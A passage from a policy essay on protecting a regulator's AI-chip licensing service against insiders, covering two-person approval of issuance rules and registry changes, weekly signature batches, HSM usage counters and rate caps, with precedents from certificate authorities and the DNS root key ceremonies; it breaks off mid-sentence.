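It also helps if each checker has to answer for their own work. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), some pairs again expected the researchers to judge only their joint result. Each member found 25% fewer failures of the automated system than people working alone, and the pairs did no better than one person. Other pairs expected individual feedback after the experiment. Their members worked about as hard as people working alone, and together they found more failures than one person.

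A regulator could copy this by scoring each approver separately, but it would need to know which approvals were wrong. For routine renewals, it could usually tell only for requests it had planted itself.

Keeping the checkers apart also seems to matter. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to look for misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. The published summary doesn't compare either arrangement with one person working alone, so the result is better evidence about how to organize a second check than about whether to have one. A licensing service could easily enforce independence by hiding each approver's answer from the other, whereas the Sydney hospital's detailed written policy failed to ensure it.

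The Sydney nurses did better when the decision to double-check was their own. For medicines that didn't require a second nurse, they asked for one about a quarter of the time, and there were 29 errors per 100 doses with the extra check and 37 without. They didn't choose at random, so part of the difference may reflect which nurses asked and for which medicines. But the result fits the position of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient safety organization, which argued for keeping independent double checks but using them judiciously in its reply to Koyama and colleagues, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*.

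The Claude Code figures suggest that plans deserve that attention more than single commands do. Users refused only 3% of requests to run a single command but rejected 39% of plans for a whole piece of work. The higher rate suggests that people were reading the plans, though it doesn't prove better judgment, since a user may reject a plan simply because they want something else. There are fewer plans than commands, no two are alike, and each describes what the tool intends to do in terms the user can judge.

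Two people can't meaningfully check every renewal because there are far too many, they look nearly identical, and the approver can't tell from the screen whether the registry is accurate. Software can compare a device ID with a registry entry more reliably than a tired person can. Human judgment is more useful for a proposal to change the wait between licenses from five days to five hours. An approver can weigh that proposal after seeing the old and new values and an estimate of how many extra licenses the change would allow, provided that the screen shows the change the service will actually make. A few unusual requests also call for human judgment, such as one for a chip that its owner once reported stolen.

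People would still get some of these decisions wrong. Judging a rule change requires critical analysis, and people in the rail simulation were less accurate at tasks of that kind than at matching information. But the regulator could give reviewers time for each decision. If there were ten rule changes a week and two experienced people each spent two hours on every one, the work would take 40 hours a week. Checking renewals in the example fleet would take 40 hours of labor every 25 minutes.

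## Two-person approval of the issuance rules and the chip registry

If people can't usefully check each renewal, they can set the rules for what the issuing service accepts and let software apply them. Two people would have to approve every change to the issuance policy, and every change to the chip registry that could affect a chip's eligibility. The service could then renew a million chips a week on its own, and no single employee could change which chips it renews by editing a rule or a record.

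### An example policy

A usable issuance policy can be very short. In this one, the service grants a license only if all five conditions hold:

1. The chip registry contains the device ID and shows no open theft report for it.
2. The registered owner is eligible, and the chip's registered site is in a permitted country.
3. The chip has produced a valid attestation within the past seven days.
4. The licenses that the chip already holds have no more than two days left to run in total.
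5. The new license runs for no more than seven days.

The fourth condition replaces the five-day wait in the Ohio example, because that wait would let an owner stockpile licensed time. An owner who requested a seven-day license every five days would collect 73 licenses in a year, worth 511 days. Unused licenses don't expire in Petrie's 2024 design, so by the end of the year the owner would have 146 spare days to use after a cutoff. The fourth condition prevents this by counting all the outstanding time. A reviewer could easily miss the flaw in the five-day wait, because it sounds stricter than it is.

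### From draft to active rule

Suppose some data centers are air-gapped, meaning their chips are kept off all outside networks, and staff have to carry attestations out by hand. The operators ask the regulator to accept attestations up to 30 days old. An engineer drafts a new third condition requiring that the chip has produced a valid attestation within the past seven days or that the registry lists its site as air-gapped. The engineer meant to relax the time limit, but this wording drops the attestation requirement for those sites.

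The draft goes to two reviewers who had no part in writing it, and each records a decision before seeing the other's. The new clause is only a few words long and looks reasonable. The reviewers would have a much better chance of catching the mistake if they also saw which chips and customers would newly qualify for licenses. The service can identify these by applying the old and new policies to every request from the past month and to every chip in the registry, including chips that have never requested a license.

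In this invented case, 6,000 chips fail the old policy but pass the new one. Twelve established operators own 5,400 of them, and those chips' attestations are 8 to 30 days old. The other 600 have never produced an attestation, and 500 of those belong to a company that registered its site three weeks ago. With this comparison, even a reviewer who isn't good at reading code can see a reason to ask about that company.

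The engineer rewrites the condition to accept attestations up to 30 days old from air-gapped sites, and a second comparison lists only the 5,400 expected chips. Once both reviewers approve, the service runs the new policy in the background for a week without acting on its answers. Staff look into any result that the comparison didn't predict. The service then applies the new policy to one of the twelve operators and, a week later, to all of them. The gradual release limits how many irrevocable licenses a mistake could produce.

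The service should keep the old version in case the new one causes trouble. But restoring it should also need approval, or an insider could revive a looser rule that the regulator had withdrawn. Changes to the rate cap should need approval too.

The idea of reviewing a change by its effects is about two decades old. In *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) presented a tool that lists everything a change would newly permit. They tried it on a university's grading rules. A careless edit gave teaching assistants the same rights as professors, and the tool listed eight new kinds of access. Four involved official grades, which teaching assistants were not supposed to access.

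A later edit, which let professors' relatives take courses, was harder to judge. The list showed that some of the new permissions involved professors, but a reviewer would still have had to realize that a professor married to another professor could now both receive and assign grades. The example doesn't show how often a busy reviewer would notice such a problem.

### Changes that affect nobody yet

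An insider could exploit the fact that the comparisons cover only past requests and current chips. For example, an engineer could add a clause that exempts any owner whose name contains a certain word, when no such owner exists yet. The comparison would show no differences, both reviewers would approve the change, and an accomplice could register a company with that word in its name a month later.

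Automated reasoning tools can catch this because they test a policy against every possible request. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses one called Zelkova to analyze its customers' access rules. According to AWS, Zelkova translates the rules into mathematical statements and proves or disproves claims about them, whereas an ordinary simulator tests one request at a time.

A similar tool is freely available for Cedar, an open-source language for writing access rules. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, it compares two versions of a policy and reports whether the new one is equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable (each version allows something the other refuses). It would report the rules with the engineer's clause added as more permissive, even though no current chip benefits.

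In an AWS example, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing service into three that together seem to mean the same thing. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, because the rule that blocks strangers from viewing private photos now also blocks the photos' owners.

AWS (2025) suggests that security teams automatically approve policies that conform to their standards and look more closely at the rest. A regulator could safely automate approval of rewrites that a tool had proved equivalent to the existing policy. It shouldn't automatically approve changes that only make the policy stricter, because a mistake like the one in the photo example could stop a lawful owner's chips.

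These tools can't check facts that lie outside the policy. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* notes that the checks can't determine whether an account belongs to a particular organization. Similarly, a tool could prove that a chip licensing policy grants licenses only to eligible owners, but it couldn't check whether the owner named in the registry has the chip.

### The registry needs the same protection

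A false registry entry is harder to notice than a bad rule, because it may affect only one chip and testing the rules will not reveal it. If changing the rules required two people but one clerk could edit the registry alone, a smuggler would only need to bribe that clerk.

Changing the policy can also make a registry field more sensitive. Once air-gapped sites get 30 days, anyone who can mark a site as air-gapped can relax the attestation rule for every chip there. Two people should therefore approve changes to any field that the policy uses. They should also approve changes to an owner's contact details if staff use those details to confirm requests, since a clerk could otherwise substitute an accomplice's phone number.

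One employee may need to record a theft quickly, but could also use a false theft report to cut off a lawful owner. Under weekly licenses, a second person would often have a few days to confirm or cancel the report before the chip stopped working.

The second person also needs evidence from outside the licensing agency, because a false request can match a false registry entry. Web certificate authorities face the same problem with extended validation (EV) certificates, which identify the organization behind a website as well as its domain name. The *EV Guidelines 2.0.4* from their industry body, the CA/Browser Forum, require them to verify applicants through sources such as government records. A database that the certificate authority controls doesn't count as an independent source.

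An authority can confirm that an employee is authorized to act for a company by asking someone else there, for instance by calling the company's main number. An authority operating in the United States must also take reasonable steps to check applicants against the Bureau of Industry and Security's lists of denied persons and entities. A chip licensing agency would need the same lists.

Manufacturers could provide independent evidence about the chips. Petrie notes that attestation requires the manufacturer to keep track of each device's public key. Before two people approved a new registry entry, software could check the chip's attestation against that record. The approvers could also compare the claimed owner with the manufacturer's sales records. These checks would show whether the chip was genuine and who first bought it, but not who has it now.

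### What certificate authorities leave to people

Certificate authorities are the best precedent for dividing work between people and software. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets their common rules. The main rules are in its *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026), and the web edition, *Latest Baseline Requirements*, has further rules on storing keys. The Forum's *Latest Network and Certificate System Security Requirements* (2025) cover system access and system changes.

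| Act | Human involvement the rules require |
|---|---|
| Issuing an ordinary website certificate | None specified, but software must test the certificate for technical errors before signing |
| Signing with a root key, the master key that vouches for an authority's everyday keys | A direct command from one authorized person |
| Generating an authority's signing key | Several people, with knowledge of the secret split among them |
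| Backing up, storing or recovering that key | At least two people |
| Getting physical access to a root system | At least two people |
| Issuing an EV certificate | At least two people |
| Changing the issuing systems | A documented process, with no set number of approvers |

Most of the Forum's rules that require several people protect keys. The process for changing the issuing systems must identify risks and, where applicable, include ways to reverse a change. Authorities must also log the introduction of each new certificate profile, a template for what a certificate contains. But the rules don't require two people to approve a change to the software's criteria for granting certificates, so two-person approval of an issuance policy would go beyond them.

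EV certificates come closer to the approval that a chip registry needs. The EV guidelines don't allow one person to both validate an applicant and authorize the certificate. For example, one specialist might verify all the information and another approve the certificate. Someone who didn't collect the information must also review the whole file for discrepancies, and the second specialist can do this.

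These issuers have two people act on individual certificates, but that does not show that two people could approve chip renewals. An EV reviewer has a file of documents to examine, and until March 2026 a certificate could last up to 398 days. The limit is now 200 days and will fall to 47 in March 2029, when each website will need about eight certificates a year. But people mainly judge the organization, and the guidelines reduce repeated work by letting one request support several certificates for the same organization and by letting issuers reuse many earlier checks.

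### The 2025 change to multi-party control

In June 2025 the CA/Browser Forum adopted *Ballot NS-008v3*, with 15 issuers and three browser makers in favor and none against. Its network security rules had required certificate authorities to assign staff roles in a way consistent with multi-party control, which requires at least two authorized people to log in before either gets access. The ballot replaced this with separation of duties, dividing tasks so that no single person has complete control over a sensitive operation. Multi-party control remains mandatory for physical access to root systems. The ballot's published summary doesn't explain the change, which authorities had to comply with by November 12, 2025.

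The new wording lets a person act alone within their own job. A chip licensing agency could satisfy it by having one clerk maintain the registry, one engineer write the policy and one administrator run the HSM. None of them would have complete control, but the clerk could still register smuggled chips and the engineer could still loosen the rules. Separation of duties is sensible, but each change to the policy or the registry also needs approval from two people.

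### Which requests need a person

Renewals can be automatic because nothing about the chip or its owner has changed since two people last approved them. Other requests depend on new facts that someone has to judge. Here is how the work might divide for the example fleet:

| Request | What two people would check | Assumed decisions per week |
|---|---|---|
| Routine renewal | Nothing, because software applies the policy | 0 |
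| First activation | The manufacturer's records, proof of purchase and the chips' attestations | 15 |
| Change of owner or country | The new owner's eligibility, confirmation from both companies and any export license | 8 |
| Reinstatement after a theft report | How the chip came back and who has it now | 19 |
| Exception to a rule | The reason for it and the date it will end | 10 |
| Periodic review of an owner | The company's legal status, ownership and sites | 35 |

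The counts assume that owners replace a fifth of the fleet each year in shipments of 250 chips. They also assume that 20,000 chips a year change owner or country in groups of 50, that owners recover 1,000 chips a year after reporting them stolen, and that 2,000 companies own the fleet. The number of exceptions is a guess. If each of the 87 decisions took two people an hour, they would take 174 hours a week, or four to five full-time jobs. Checking every renewal for 30 seconds would take nearly 17,000 hours.

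The savings depend heavily on approving chips by shipment rather than individually. If two people spent an hour on each new chip, first activations alone would take about 7,700 hours a week. But approving by shipment could let someone slip five smuggled chips into a shipment of 250, so software should compare every device ID with the manufacturer's list before the approvers see the request.

The periodic reviews follow the practice of certificate authorities. CA/Browser Forum rules set no special conditions for renewals, but they limit how long an issuer can rely on its earlier checks. The limit is 398 days for information about an organization and 200 days for control of a domain name, with the latter falling to 10 days in March 2029. The example assumes that two people review each owner every 398 days. Without such a limit, one mistaken approval could lead to new licenses for as long as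 the chip lasted.

The service shouldn't let whoever files a request decide which category it belongs to. Otherwise a clerk could record the sale of 500 chips as a spelling correction to the owner's name and avoid review. The CA/Browser Forum lets an issuer replacing an EV certificate rely on an earlier verified request only if the organization's details and the expiration date are unchanged and the old certificate wasn't revoked for fraud or other illegal conduct. Similarly, software could treat a chip's request as a renewal only if the owner, site and status exactly matched the last entry that two people approved. Any other request would go to a person, even if it turned out to be a spelling correction.

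The Forum also requires each authority to define high-risk requests in its own procedures and to verify them further. A regulator could use a similar category for chips that meet every rule but still look suspicious, such as those of a new company that shares an address with a known smuggler.

### A signer that refuses unapproved rules

Approving a policy achieves little if an engineer can install a different one afterward. In May 2026 the security engineer Ryan Hurst proposed a way to prevent this at certificate authorities, first in Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* and then in *A CA That Produces Evidence, Not Promises*. Certificate authorities already publish their rules, and auditors check a sample of evidence against them. Hurst wants technical proof of which rules the software applied.

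In Hurst's design, one program checks requests against the rules and another asks the HSM to sign. Each runs on a separate machine, which produces an attestation that includes a digest, a short fingerprint of the program. Engineers build the rules into the program, so changing a rule changes the digest. The HSM signs only for a program whose digest is on a short published list.

In chip licensing, this would prevent an engineer's secret change to the permitted overlap, such as from two days to two hundred, from taking effect. The change would alter the program's digest, so the HSM would not sign for it. Two approvers could authorize a new policy by each signing its digest, and the HSM would accept only digests with both signatures. Hurst also wants anyone to be able to rebuild the program from its source code and get the same digest, so that the approvers could confirm that the service would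 run the rules they had read.

The signing program also produces a new attestation for every certificate, because a machine that passed its checks at startup may have changed since. The system runs on AWS and Google Cloud, but only in preproduction. It shows that engineers can build such an issuer, but regular use hasn't yet tested it against a dishonest employee.

The signing program can still receive false information. It can verify some evidence itself, such as an attestation from a customer's device. But when the checking program reports a fact that it looked up, the signing program "cannot turn that statement into ground truth", as Unmitigated Risk puts it. In chip licensing, an owner's eligibility would be such a fact.

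A licensing agency could partly fix this by having both registry approvers digitally sign each entry. The signing program would check their signatures before every renewal, so a database administrator couldn't alter the owner's name without invalidating the signatures. The administrator might still restore an older signed entry, such as one from before a theft report. To prevent that, the signing program would need a reliable record of each entry's latest version number. Even then, it would accept a false entry if both approvers had been fooled into signing it.

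A rule can also fail without anyone changing it. Hurst's system uses Cedar, which skips any rule that refers to missing information. Suppose a rule forbids licenses for chips with an open theft report. If a clerk deletes the theft-report field, Cedar skips the rule and the chip may get its license. Hurst's system avoids this by building a program only if its rules check that each optional field exists before using it.

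Data stored outside the program is another weakness. If the list of permitted countries were in a separate settings file, someone could add a country without changing the program's digest. The agency would have to build the list into the program or have two people sign it separately.

Hurst expects human auditors to keep judging whether a policy is sensible and whether the published source code matches the program. Hurst also acknowledges that current attested machines have security problems.

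### Choosing the approvers

Two approvers offer little protection if one can control the other's decision. They should report to different managers, and neither should be able to reset the other's password. The person who drafted a change shouldn't count as one of the two. For a policy change, one approver might be an engineer who understands how the rule works and the other an enforcement official who knows which companies should have chips.

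Kvashuk and Pearce both used other people's accounts, so the agency also has to make sure that two approvals come from two different people. The CA/Browser Forum requires multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a physical security key, for any account that can directly cause a certificate to be issued. Its network rules require certificate authorities to disable a departing employee's access within 24 hours and review accounts at least every three months. Similar rules might have kept Pearce out of his former colleagues' accounts.

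Chip manufacturers would be poor approvers. Refusing licenses would bring them bad publicity, and Petrie points out that they may also want to keep costs low and avoid disrupting their customers. Petrie therefore recommends that people unaffiliated with the manufacturers review the design of the licensing system. The same interests could make a manufacturer too willing to approve looser rules. A manufacturer could still supply sales records and device keys without having a vote.

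A regulator's staff might lean toward refusing licenses, since a smuggled chip could embarrass the agency more than a wrongly refused license. If both approvers work for the regulator, they may share that bias. An approver from an outside auditor or an independent public body could help, but only with access to the evidence and enough time to study it.

Several governments could also share the decision. Petrie suggested that several regulators might sign each license, but they could instead sign each version of the issuance policy, which would give each government time to rebuild the program and check which chips a change would admit. If they disagreed, the old policy would stay in force and lawful owners would keep getting renewals, whereas a dispute over individual licenses could stop their chips. But one government could also block the repair of a loophole that benefited it.

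This advantage would disappear if the policy expired automatically. Petrie and colleagues suggest that future security devices could require a firmware update about every three months, which might include new rules, and block the chip if the update didn't arrive. Four updates a year would be few enough for governments to review properly. But if each update needed every government's signature, any one government could again stop the chips.

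Governments would also have to agree on who controls the registry. If each government could add chips on its own, a corrupt official in one country could make smuggled chips eligible under rules that all the others had approved. Requiring approval from both countries when a chip crosses a border would help, because the country it left would have to confirm that the chip had been there.

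## Two-person approval of batches with a limit on number and time

Two people approve each batch in advance, setting how many licenses the issuing service may sign and over what period. When the number or the time runs out, the service stops signing until two people approve another batch. The issuance policy and the chip registry determine which chips can get licenses, but they don't limit how many licenses the service signs. Without a batch limit, an insider who found a gap in the rules could use it thousands of times before anyone noticed.

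For the example fleet of one million chips, one week's approval might have four terms:

1. The service signs at most 1,050,000 licenses.
2. It signs them between one Monday morning and the next.
3. Every license goes to a chip on an approved list taken from the registry.
4. No license runs for more than seven days.

If any of these terms were missing, an insider could exploit the gap. Unused signatures from quiet weeks would accumulate without an end date, and a single signature could keep a chip running for 700 days without a limit on license length. The weekly approval would take four hours of work if two people each spent two hours on it.

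### How large a batch should be

The extra 50,000 signatures, a margin of 5%, cover needs that nobody can predict exactly. Petrie notes that in the 2024 design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its license. If the average chip restarted four times a year and lost half a license each time, replacements would take about 38,500 signatures a week. New chips would take about 3,800 more, since owners replace a fifth of the fleet each year. That leaves about 7,700 for weeks with more renewals than usual.

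An insider could also exploit the margin. In an ordinary week, someone who had got 7,700 smuggled chips past the registry's approvers could license them all without using up the count. The regulator could reduce the margin by approving replacements separately, with one signature per listed chip for routine renewals and a smaller allowance for chips that had restarted.

A margin that is too small would stop lawful chips. A data center that lost power to 60,000 chips would need more replacements than the whole margin allows. Two people would then have to approve a supplementary batch for that site. They could make this decision well because they could call the operator and confirm the power cut.

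The length of the period matters too:

| Period | Maximum signatures | Approvals per year | Margin within one approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 150,000 | 365 | about 7,100 |
| 1 week | 1,050,000 | 52 | 50,000 |
| 13 weeks | 13,650,000 | 4 | 650,000 |

Weekly approval is a reasonable compromise for seven-day licenses, partly because each batch then lists each chip about once. Daily approval would limit the damage from each mistake the most, but people would be tempted to approve 365 nearly identical requests a year without reading them. They would pay more attention to quarterly requests, but one bad approval could do 13 times as much damage as a bad weekly one. An insider could still use up a week's signatures in an hour unless the service also had a rate cap.

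### Signing licenses in advance

The simplest way to enforce a batch's limits is to sign the whole batch at once. Two people approve a complete list of licenses, the HSM signs them in one session, and staff lock the HSM away until the next week. At 1,000 signatures a second, a million licenses would take about 17 minutes. Petrie's 2024 license suits this method because the regulator can fill in every field without any data from the chip.

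After the session, an insider couldn't create a license for another chip. The insider's remaining opportunities are to add smuggled chips to the list before the approvers see it or to hand over finished licenses early.

Early release is serious because these licenses carry no dates. Suppose the regulator signed 13 weeks of licenses for every chip, and an insider sent one owner the full set for their chips. The owner could load them in order and keep computing for 13 weeks after the regulator decided to cut them off. If someone leaked all the stored licenses, every chip in the fleet could keep running for that long.

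Because the licenses would already be signed, staff would have to prevent stockpiling at release, by asking for proof that a chip had used its earlier licenses before giving it a new one. They would also have to withhold signed licenses for any chip that its owner had reported stolen. The release system would therefore need as much protection as the signing key. Signing only a week ahead would at least keep the number of stored licenses small.

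An issuer can't sign licenses in advance under the main 2025 design, because each license must be signed for a random number that the chip has just generated. Petrie also sketches a backup type of security block that combines its own ID with a counter instead of a random number. An issuer could predict those values and sign licenses for them in advance, but that would make stockpiling possible again.

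### Certifying a working key

Two people could instead approve a temporary working key. The regulator would keep its main signing key offline and use it once a week, under dual control, to sign a certificate for the working key. The issuing service would sign licenses with the working key, and each chip would check both the license and the certificate. Petrie's designs check licenses directly against the regulator's public key, so they would need to add the certificate check.

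The main advantage is that the most valuable key is out of reach nearly all the time. That matters most in the 2025 design, because nobody could replace the public key in the circuits after a theft.

But a certificate doesn't limit how many licenses the working key signs. It may not limit the time either, because a chip that only counts its own clock cycles or operations can't detect when the certificate's expiry date has passed. A stolen working key might therefore keep producing acceptable licenses for years.

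With the 2024 design, the regulator could solve much of this by tying each working key to a few license IDs and a maximum allowance. A chip never accepts the same license ID twice, so a thief with one week's key could give each chip only a few extra licenses. The 2025 blocks keep no record of used licenses, so they would need a trustworthy clock or a permanent record of which working keys had expired.

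### The ceremonies for the internet's root zone

The best-documented example of this arrangement protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of the system, is a file that lists where computers can find the operators of .com, .org and all other endings. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the file.

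ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, holds the main key, and Verisign, a US company, holds the working key and uses it whenever data in the zone changes. The main key signs only keys, according to *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, by Verisign's Duane Wessels on CircleID. Four times a year, people gather at one of two secure sites, in Virginia and California, to authorize the keys for the next quarter. Verisign's systems then sign the zone without further approval from them.

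#### Who has to be there

ICANN's root zone staff, known as IANA, publish the rules. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people for a signing ceremony:

- An administrator runs the ceremony, and two internal witnesses observe it.
- Two controllers each know the combination to one of two safes. One safe holds the HSMs and the other holds the cards that activate them.
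- Three crypto officers, who come from outside ICANN and Verisign, each bring a physical key to a deposit box containing one of those cards.
- A system administrator deals with equipment failures.

Each site has seven crypto officers, and any three can activate the HSM. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card, so the security comes from the locked boxes and the people watching.

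IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS* (2020), an earlier statement of its practices, put the chance of finding a dishonest group able to use the key at less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. This is consistent with the chance of about one in three million that results if two people are available for each of the other four essential roles. On the same assumption, the chance that two designated approvers at a licensing agency would both be dishonest is one in 400. A larger pool of approvers would make it easier to cover vacations, but if any two from a pool of four could approve, the chance of finding two dishonest ones would rise to about one in 70.

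These calculations treat each approver's dishonesty as independent of the other's, but a briber would approach people who were likely to cooperate with each other. Using approvers from separate organizations helps with that. IANA didn't let anyone with a role in accessing the main key have a role in accessing Verisign's working key, and it kept auditors out of both groups.

#### What they check

A month or two before the ceremony, Verisign sends IANA a request containing the public keys for the next quarter. The request divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days, with a set of keys to sign for each.

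At the ceremony, staff start a laptop from a read-only disc and load the request from a USB drive. The signing program checks that whoever made the request holds the secret half of the working key. It then displays nine lines with the start date, end date and key numbers for each slot.

The program also calculates a digest of the request and displays it as 32 ordinary words. Wessels gives an example from 2022 that begins "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk". A Verisign employee proves their identity and employment, then reads out the words calculated from Verisign's own copy. The others compare these with the words on the screen, and if they match, the administrator tells the program to sign. IANA's procedure also allows an automatic check that links the request to the previous one.

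The whole request fits on a screen, so the participants can check all of it, but they don't examine the records that Verisign will later sign. An insider at Verisign could misuse the working key to sign a false record, and nothing in the ceremony would reveal it.

Each signature lasts no more than 21 days, and none may expire more than 180 days after the ceremony. Computers check the date when they verify DNS signatures, so these limits work even if someone releases a signature early, a protection that undated chip licenses lack.

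The participants can also approve alternatives in advance. At the August 2026 ceremony, they signed four versions of the next quarter's keys, according to the logs in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026). One version moved to a new main key, and the others delayed or reversed the change. ICANN made the switch on October 11 and reported that it had gone as planned, though some systems had problems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). A chip regulator could prepare both a stricter batch and a normal one before an expected rule change, but it would have to ensure that the service could use only one.

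IANA publishes the script, the logs and video of each ceremony. Small departures from the script seem to be common. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC (2025), the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, described the April 2025 ceremony as the first without any departures in the officer's two years of service.

#### When people can't attend

In April 2020, COVID-19 travel restrictions kept most crypto officers away from the key signing ceremony. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranked four options, from holding a normal ceremony down to stopping signing of the root zone, which risked widespread outages.

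ICANN settled on a ceremony with seven people in the room and the officers taking part by video. The officers had passed the items they held to different ICANN employees, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. The group signed nine months of keys instead of three, so nobody would have to meet again that year. ICANN planned to hold the extra signatures and release them to Verisign on the normal schedule.

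When IANA raised the possibility of using the officers' credentials in their absence, Myasoedov (2020) replied on a public mailing list that doing so would "shatter confidence" in the model.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) still allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes, while filming themselves, if they can't get enough officers in time. If neither site is available, they may create a temporary main key elsewhere. So the outside officers can't physically prevent ICANN from using the key, but they make it hard to do so secretly.

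A chip regulator would have less time than IANA to respond to a missed approval. IANA holds each ceremony at least 33 days before the new signatures take effect. Under the example policy, an owner can renew a chip's license when it has two days left, so the first chips would stop about two days after the approvers missed a Monday deadline. The approvers should therefore approve each batch several days before it starts.

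### A counter inside the HSM

The regulator could also leave the signing key in its HSM and limit how many times the HSM will use it. According to Thales' *Object Usage Count*, operators of its commercial Luna HSMs can already set a maximum number of uses for a key, after which every request to sign with it returns an error.

The limit can be set no higher than about 4.29 billion signatures. That would last the example fleet more than 75 years, but at the two billion signatures a day that Petrie assumed in 2025, it would run out in just over two days.

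Luna's demonstration tool takes the maximum number of signatures in hexadecimal, a notation that uses 16 digits instead of ten. A limit of 1,050,000 must be entered as 100590, and someone who typed 1050000 would authorize 17.1 million signatures. Thales' sample screen converts hexadecimal 0e to 15, when it is 14. Approvers should see the limit as an ordinary decimal number before they agree to it.

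Another Thales product, the ProtectToolkit software, comes closer to a full batch approval. Its guide *Key management* describes keys that can have a start date, an end date and a maximum number of uses. The HSM deletes a key with a use limit after someone copies it, because the copy would double the remaining uses.

An authorized person can change the limits remotely by signing a small file called a ticket. According to Thales' *CTLIMITS*, the ticket identifies the HSM and the key and is valid for one day by default. A regulator could require two people to use the key that signs tickets, so that an operator could deliver the weekly ticket but not create one.

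A ticket can change both the maximum number of uses and the count of past uses. Raising the maximum each week would be safer than resetting the count to zero, because an operator would gain nothing by delivering the same ticket twice.

Keys from Entrust, another manufacturer, can have a time limit and a usage limit, as its *Key Management* explains. Entrust's *Access Control* describes a separate feature that loads keys only when enough people from a group present their smart cards. Together, these features could let two card holders start a signing session that ends after a set time or number of signatures.

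If the service ran two HSMs for reliability, each with its own counter, the regulator would have to divide the batch between them, because giving each the full 1,050,000 signatures would double the limit. But if the batch were divided equally and one HSM failed on Monday, only half the signatures would be left.

A counter also limits only the number of signatures and doesn't check what is being signed. An insider could use the approved signatures for smuggled chips, or for licenses that last 700 days. The signing program would have to enforce the approved list and the seven-day maximum, which is another reason to have the HSM accept only programs that two people have approved. An insider could also cut off lawful owners by using up the whole batch on useless signatures, which would take under 18 minutes at 1,000 a second.

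| | Licenses signed in advance | Weekly working key | HSM counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What two people approve | A list of specific licenses | One key | A number of signatures |
| Limit on number | Exact | None, unless combined with other limits | Exact for each HSM |
| What an insider could still do | Add chips before approval or release licenses early | Sign false licenses for as long as chips accept the key | Sign false licenses up to the limit or waste the batch |
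| Fit with the 2024 design | Works as it is | Chips must also check a certificate | Works as it is |
| Fit with the 2025 design | Doesn't work with random numbers | Chips must also check a certificate | Works, but counts blocks instead of chips |

The counter is probably the best place to start, because it works with both designs and needs no change to the chips. A regulator designing new chips could add a working key and keep it in an HSM with a counter. Anyone wanting to exceed the limit would then have to extract the working key from the HSM, and the main key would stay offline.

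### What approvers can check

Two people can't read a list of a million chips, but they can check how it differs from last week's. Suppose the new list adds 3,790 chips, and the registry shows that pairs of approvers accepted 15 shipments of 250 chips that week, a total of 3,750. That leaves 40 unexplained chips for the approvers to ask about. Software could match the other additions to their shipments and keep the batch closed until someone had accounted for the 40.

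Totals by owner and country would expose other problems, such as a company whose chips needed three times as many replacement licenses as other companies' chips. The weekly comparison would still miss smuggled chips that had been on the list for months, because they would appear in neither the additions nor any unusual total.

The approvers also need to know that the service will use the list they reviewed. Each could calculate the list's digest on a separate offline computer and compare it with the digest in the batch approval. If even one device ID differed, the digests wouldn't match. But a match shows only that the two copies are identical, so if both came from a server that an insider controlled, the approvers would confirm a false list. The comparison is useful at the root zone ceremony because Verisign's representative brings a digest of Verisign's own copy.

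When every approver relies on the same display, one false display can deceive them all, as happened in the February 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Bybit required several people to sign transfers from the wallet that held much of its ether. Thieves altered the web interface the signers used so that it showed a routine transfer, while the data they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. The thieves took about $1.5 billion, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Additional signers using the same interface would have seen the same false transfer.

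A compromised screen could show a limit of 1.05 million while the ticket allowed 105 million. Each approver should therefore have a separate device that reads the ticket directly and displays the limit, the dates, the key and the digest of the list in plain terms. It should also recalculate the totals and the changes since last week, using a copy of the previous list that the approver already holds. Different teams should maintain the two approvers' devices so that one corrupt engineer couldn't alter both.

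## Caps on how fast licenses can be issued

A weekly batch approval limits how many licenses an insider can misuse, but not how quickly. Without a rate cap, an insider could issue the example fleet's whole weekly batch in minutes. With a cap of 8,000 licenses an hour, this would take five and a half days, and staff might notice the misuse before it was over.

A rate cap applies equally to false and lawful licenses, so it also delays lawful owners who need many at once. The regulator has to set the cap low enough to slow misuse but high enough that owners can recover from a power cut without much added delay.

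### The token bucket

The simplest cap is a counter that resets every hour. Its weakness is that someone could get 8,000 licenses just before the reset and another 8,000 just after it. A token bucket avoids this by refilling gradually:

1. The service starts with a stock of tokens, up to a maximum of *B*.
2. It gains *R* tokens an hour at a steady pace, and discards any that would take the stock above *B*.
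3. Each license it signs costs one token.
4. When no tokens are left, further requests wait or fail.

Let's Encrypt, a free web certificate authority, limits its customers with token buckets (*Rate Limits*, 2025). An account can order 300 certificates at once and then regains one order every 36 seconds, so an empty bucket takes three hours to refill. Let's Encrypt describes this limit as 300 orders every three hours, but an account with a full bucket could place 300 immediately and nearly 300 more over the next three hours. A regulator that caps licenses this way has to count the initial burst as well as the refill rate.

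### How many false licenses a cap allows

Suppose an insider starts requesting false licenses and somebody detects it *T* hours later. In that time the service can use the *B* tokens it started with and the *RT* tokens it gains, so it signs at most *RT* + *B* licenses. If lawful owners need *d* licenses an hour and the service keeps supplying them, *dT* of the tokens go to lawful licenses. The number of false licenses is then at most

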